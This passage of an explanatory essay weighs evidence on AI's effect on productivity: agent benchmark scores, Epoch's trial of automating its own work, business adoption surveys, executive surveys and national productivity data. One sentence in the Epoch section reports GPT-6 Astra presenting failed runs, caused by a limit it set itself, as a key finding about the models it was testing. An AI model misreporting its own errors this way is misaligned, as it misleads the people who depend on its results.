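### From time saved to output gained

A large saving on one task becomes a smaller gain in a whole job. For example, suppose that programming takes up a fifth of an engineer's week and AI cuts that time by 56%. This frees about 11% of the week. If the engineer spreads the freed time over the whole job, output rises by

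1 / (1 − 0.20 × 0.56) − 1 ≈ 13%

Programming is a fifth of the job, so even if AI did all of it instantly, output would rise by only 25%. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain further. An agent that also handled planning and testing would raise this limit, which is one reason results from early coding assistants are weak evidence about agents.

The employer's gain may be even smaller. If a company's lawyers draft contracts faster, the company produces more only if it has more contracts to sign. Otherwise, to benefit, it has to employ fewer lawyers or give them other useful work. The Danish users' "other tasks" may have been worth less than the ones AI sped up.

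In a May survey by METR (2026), participants at the median thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People with a fast tool take on jobs that they would otherwise have skipped, and those jobs are often worth less than the ones they would have done anyway.

Even the lower figures are probably too high. Respondents later estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the experienced developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the groups and measures differ. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

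### How far the tools have moved

The early studies tested assistants that suggested replies or code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether agents could do entire projects. Its 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers, came from fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

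The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026, helped by better software for running the model as an agent. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November, according to results Anthropic released with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Such progress makes Acemoglu's inputs from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 period look outdated. His guess of a 7% labor saving in hard tasks looks especially outdated because, like those tasks, many of the freelance projects lack a clear measure of success. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned detailed scoring checklists because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

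The index covers only part of the economy, however. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. That excludes most work in health care, construction and hospitality, the sectors that worry Spence.

A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that a firm would save 41.3% of its labor. Suppose a firm gives every project to an agent, spends 15% of the usual labor on briefing it and checking the result, and has a person redo each failure from scratch. The share of labor saved is then the success rate minus 15 percentage points.

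| Best published score | Projects completed | Labor saved in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | −12.5% |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 0.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 26.3% |

In October 2025 the firm would have lost by using the agent. By November 2026 it would save about as much as the 27% in Acemoglu's formula, but the savings would apply to whole projects, including kinds of work he thought AI would barely help with. The 15% is an assumption, and the illustration ignores the agent's cost. A sensible firm would save more by choosing projects that suit the agent and repairing failures instead of starting over, though missed mistakes would reduce the savings.

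Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) show in *We tried to automate Epoch* how much work it can take to check AI output. They gave models regular tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and judged the results by the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer would need to understand the experiment to catch this error.

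Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models still fell short of Epoch's standard. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

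## Firm surveys, national statistics and economists' forecasts

Spence's forecast depends on AI spreading through the whole economy. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, a quarter of American businesses with employees used AI in some part of their work, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The share varies widely between sectors. The table adds July figures from CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* and a May figure for retail from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figures in the last three rows, from Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), are the oldest and probably too low by now.

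| Sector | Businesses using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 25.0% | Late October 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | Late October 2026 |
| Information | 43.7% | July 2026 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.6% | July 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | July 2026 |
| Retail | about 14% | May 2026 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | Winter 2025–26 |
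| Construction | under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Hotels and restaurants | under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |

Spence worried that health care, construction and hospitality would adopt AI late. He seems to be right about construction and hospitality, but health care's adoption rate has stayed slightly above the national average for the past year. Within health care, nursing homes and other residential facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

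Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. Because large firms employ so many people, the share of firms using AI understates its reach. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed 32% of workers. If that ratio has held, about 44% of employees now work for a firm that uses AI. But a firm counts as a user even if only one marketing employee uses a chatbot to write slogans, so these figures measure how widely AI has spread, not how much work it does.

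Changes in the Census Bureau's survey make its older figures hard to compare with newer ones. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Since October 2026, following an executive order, the question has referred to "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The share answering yes has barely changed since.

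Some other measures are much higher. McKinsey reported in November 2025 that 88% of firms used AI. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gap to the samples, because the Census Bureau surveys a representative 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large corporations. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but that figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who may not be typical either.

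In January 2026, firms expected the share using AI to rise by 4.7 percentage points by July, but it rose by 4.0, CRE Daily reports. In July they expected a further 2.8 points within six months, and the share rose by that much in about three. Nearly two-thirds of firms with no plans to use AI say it isn't relevant to their business. A roofing company, for example, may be right about that today, and if so, subsidies or training would do little to speed its adoption of AI.

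### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not changed their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

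The surveyed executives expect larger gains over the next three years than they have seen so far. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, and American executives predict 2.25%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's upper bound, converted from TFP to output per worker, is about 0.12 points a year, while fully reversing the slowdown Spence describes would take 1.3 points a year. American executives therefore expect roughly six times Acemoglu's figure and a little more than half of what a full recovery would require. These comparisons are loose because sales per employee is not the same as value added per worker. Most of the executives making these predictions have also seen no gain so far.

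Across the four countries, executives expect AI to raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%, so almost half of the expected productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. Manyika and Spence had wanted the gains to come mainly from producing more.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms use AI superficially, mainly by buying subscriptions. Executives did report productivity gains on average, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace* (2026). This need not contradict the other survey, since a few firms with large gains can make the average positive even when most have none.

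Executives perceived larger gains than those measured. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because extra revenue arrives late. Executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

Even real gains at individual firms may not add up to a national gain. Baslandze and colleagues found that the improvement came mostly from higher revenue-based total factor productivity (TFP), meaning more revenue from the same labor and capital. A bank that uses AI to win customers from another bank raises its revenue-based TFP, but the country may be no more productive. The largest gains were in finance and high-skill services, which already use AI heavily.

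Estrada's *The companies getting the most from AI* (2026) cites a separate McKinsey survey in which 37% of companies said AI had affected their profits. The higher figure may be partly due to McKinsey's sample of large companies. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies also increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, where executives have an obvious reason to sound optimistic.

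### Whether AI is visible in national productivity

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-service study, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect was finally showing up in national data. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he calculated American productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and forecasters estimated that GDP had grown at a 3.7% annual rate in the fourth quarter. If output was growing that fast with so few new workers, each worker must have been producing more.

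The official figures turned out somewhat weaker than Brynjolfsson's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published two estimates for the fourth quarter, reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Productivity growth for 2025 as a whole was 2.2% in one and 2.1% in the other. From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, growth was 2.8% and 2.5%, which is close to Brynjolfsson's number, so part of the gap may come from how he measured the year. For the fourth quarter alone, the estimates were annual rates of 2.8% and 1.8%, because their figures for output growth differ.

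Revisions can also raise productivity figures. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked from mid-2024 onward but left output unchanged. This raised measured productivity, and average growth over the current business cycle was revised from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Some of the apparent surge therefore began earlier than the previous figures had shown.

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with data, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). For the second quarter, Newsroom America reported a first estimate of 1.4%, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gives 2.1%. These swings largely cancel out over four quarters, and growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026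 was 2.1%, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

That is almost double the 1.1% average of 2010–2018 but below the 2.9% of 1998–2007. It is slightly below the average for the current business cycle, even though the share of firms using AI rose by nearly half during the year. This is only weak evidence against an AI effect, because productivity jumped in the third quarter of 2025, which makes growth over the following year look smaller.

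Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI "is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

Timing is another problem for Brynjolfsson's case. Productivity growth began to accelerate at the start of 2023 and averaged 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025, according to Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a few weeks before the acceleration began, and late in 2023 just 3–5% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Something else must have started the acceleration, and it may still be raising productivity growth.

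One or two years of strong productivity growth could have many causes, since output per hour also rises when firms meet new demand without hiring, install more equipment, or when low-productivity businesses close. The survey of executives allows a rough estimate of how much AI could have contributed. At most 11% of them reported any effect. If their firms produce 11% of output, they would have had to become about 12% more productive in 2025 alone to explain the whole increase in productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.7%. If growth rose only to the Bureau's 2.2%, they would have needed a gain of about 7%. If the firms are large and produce a quarter of output, the required gains fall to about 5% and 3%. Gains of that size are possible, but few firms used AI intensively enough to make them likely.

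Better evidence would show productivity rising most in the industries and firms that use AI most. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed to information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth. This is the right kind of comparison, but the sector sells AI as well as using it. When other companies spend more on AI, software firms' sales rise even if AI has not made their own programmers faster.

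In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked at investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity together. They concluded that AI's effect on aggregate productivity "appears to be small so far" and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of the work in June 2026, so it does not cover the summer and fall, when business use of AI grew quickly.

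### The J-curve and general-purpose technologies

Brynjolfsson explains the earlier lack of visible gains with the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to reorganize its records so that AI can use them. Their work will pay off for years, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output, so measured output per worker falls by about 5%. Once the system works, the five return to their usual jobs and everyone produces more. Measured productivity then rises faster than true productivity, because statisticians left out most of the earlier investment. Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is now moving from investment to a "harvest phase".

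Slok replied that AI may or may not follow a J-curve. Weak productivity data cannot settle the question, because they would be expected both early in a J-curve and from a technology that has little effect. Evidence on investment is more useful. If most firms have only bought subscriptions, as Baslandze and colleagues found, few have done the reorganizing that would hide gains now and produce them later. Brynjolfsson himself describes the firms that have automated whole processes with agents as "a small cohort of power users".

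The longer-term case for a surge depends on whether AI is a general-purpose technology, as Spence believes. Baily and colleagues test for wide adoption, follow-on innovations and continued improvement in the technology, and find evidence of all three. For adoption, they cite the surveys above and a Gallup poll in which half of American workers had used AI at work, though only 13% used it daily. The follow-on innovations include coding agents and tools that let robots use AI models. For improvement, they cite research showing that the cost of training a given model halved about every eight months through 2024. Graphics chips that cost about $300 performed some 50 times as many calculations per second in 2024 as in 2007.

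A lasting surge may also depend on faster research. Baily and colleagues think generative AI can speed up research, for instance by filling gaps in data or helping to design products. But their evidence is mostly patents, scientists' use of AI and companies' remarks to investors. This evidence shows that researchers use AI and invent new kinds of it, but not that they make more discoveries for the same cost.

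They expect AI to raise labor productivity noticeably but say the size and timing are very uncertain. The gains from computing arrived about fifty years after the invention of the transistor, partly because firms had to invest and reorganize first. They also point out that earlier digital technology, including older forms of machine learning, already contributes to today's growth. If that contribution is fading, generative AI must replace it before growth can rise, so AI could be a general-purpose technology and still not produce a surge in growth.

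### Gains that GDP misses

In the June 2026 interview with Khanna, Spence argued that AI's benefits may not appear in national income statistics for years. He expected some to come as free services, like search engines and navigation apps, and others as better quality in health care, education and professional work. Of AI in medicine, he said, "We'll know something important has happened – but we won't have data that proves it". As an earlier example, he said economic data barely captured the improvement in computers, though a $1,500 computer today does what a supercomputer once did.

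Spence's argument is more convincing for medicine and teaching than for computers. US statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s, but a better diagnosis or a better lesson is much harder to price. Spence also joked that doctors might spend more time on the golf course. Output per hour would capture that gain if surveys recorded the doctors' shorter hours, but output per worker, which he seems to use, could miss it.

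Unmeasured gains can hide a surge only if statisticians miss more growth than they used to. If they always missed half a percentage point a year and AI raised true growth by a full point, measured growth would also rise by a full point.

Spence also expects benefits that free services cannot provide, such as less pressure on prices and a more affordable energy transition. A free AI tutor, however valuable to a student, does not relieve a shortage of builders or help pay for power lines, so at least part of the surge he described must show up in measured output.

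Spence's forecast would look doubtful if hospitals, building firms and hotels of all sizes routinely used AI and, some years later, their output per worker was still growing no faster than in the 2010s. Researchers could also look for improvements in quality that the statistics miss, such as shorter waits, fewer medical errors or better survival rates. If they found none, the measurement argument would fail too. If AI never reached those sectors, his condition would not be met, and the forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted.

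In 2024, Spence guessed that measurable effects on labor productivity might start to appear by the end of the decade, so weak evidence in 2026 does not count against him. But in his 2026 argument, he prepares readers for effects that they cannot measure, and he has not said how much of the productivity surge he expects should be measurable.

Brynjolfsson's claim does not fully fit Spence's position either. If AI did double productivity growth in 2025, it did so years earlier than Spence guessed, and when fewer than a fifth of firms used it. A surge would then depend less on diffusion than Spence believes.

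### Where economists stand

In late 2025 the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked panels of American and European economists whether AI would substantially raise growth in real income per person over the next ten years. The center's *AI and Growth* gives the results, weighted by each economist's confidence.

| Answer | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
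| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

Very few economists share Acemoglu's position, but almost none are strongly confident of the opposite. The question did not define "substantial", but Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, thought it more likely than not that AI would raise productivity growth by at least 0.5 percentage points. That is about four times Acemoglu's upper bound for output per worker and less than half of the increase needed to return to Spence's earlier growth rate.

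Acemoglu disagreed with the panel's statement. He wrote to the Kent Clark Center that substantial growth requires applications that raise productivity, and added, "These aren't around yet." Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago expected substantial gains. He thought early statistics would probably understate them and later ones overstate them, a pattern called the J-curve.

An earlier panel, apparently from 2023, considered the two decades after 2033. According to the Kent Clark Center, Richard Thaler asked why AI should succeed where the internet and smartphones had not "moved the needle". José Scheinkman of Columbia anticipated Spence's argument, writing that the measured effect would depend on how statisticians treat free goods and quality changes.

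Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize, was more doubtful in July 2026. He told Bloomberg that there was almost no evidence of AI clearly raising productivity and that AI was unlikely to return Western economies to their past rates of rapid growth, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026). The Federal Reserve Board economists' findings support his claim about the evidence so far. That evidence is not enough to support his prediction about growth, because Spence did not expect clear effects by 2026 either.

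The July 2026 statement that Spence and Acemoglu both signed had more than 200 signatories, including 15 Nobel laureates, Reuters reported. Senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, and their companies benefit if people believe AI will transform the economy. Anton Korinek, who organized the statement with Brynjolfsson and two other economists, said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, while AI "may give us only a few years".

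The statement warned that a transformation was possible but did not predict one, so it is consistent with very different forecasts. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled, AI raises total factor productivity in six years by about 20 times the maximum Acemoglu calculated for ten years.
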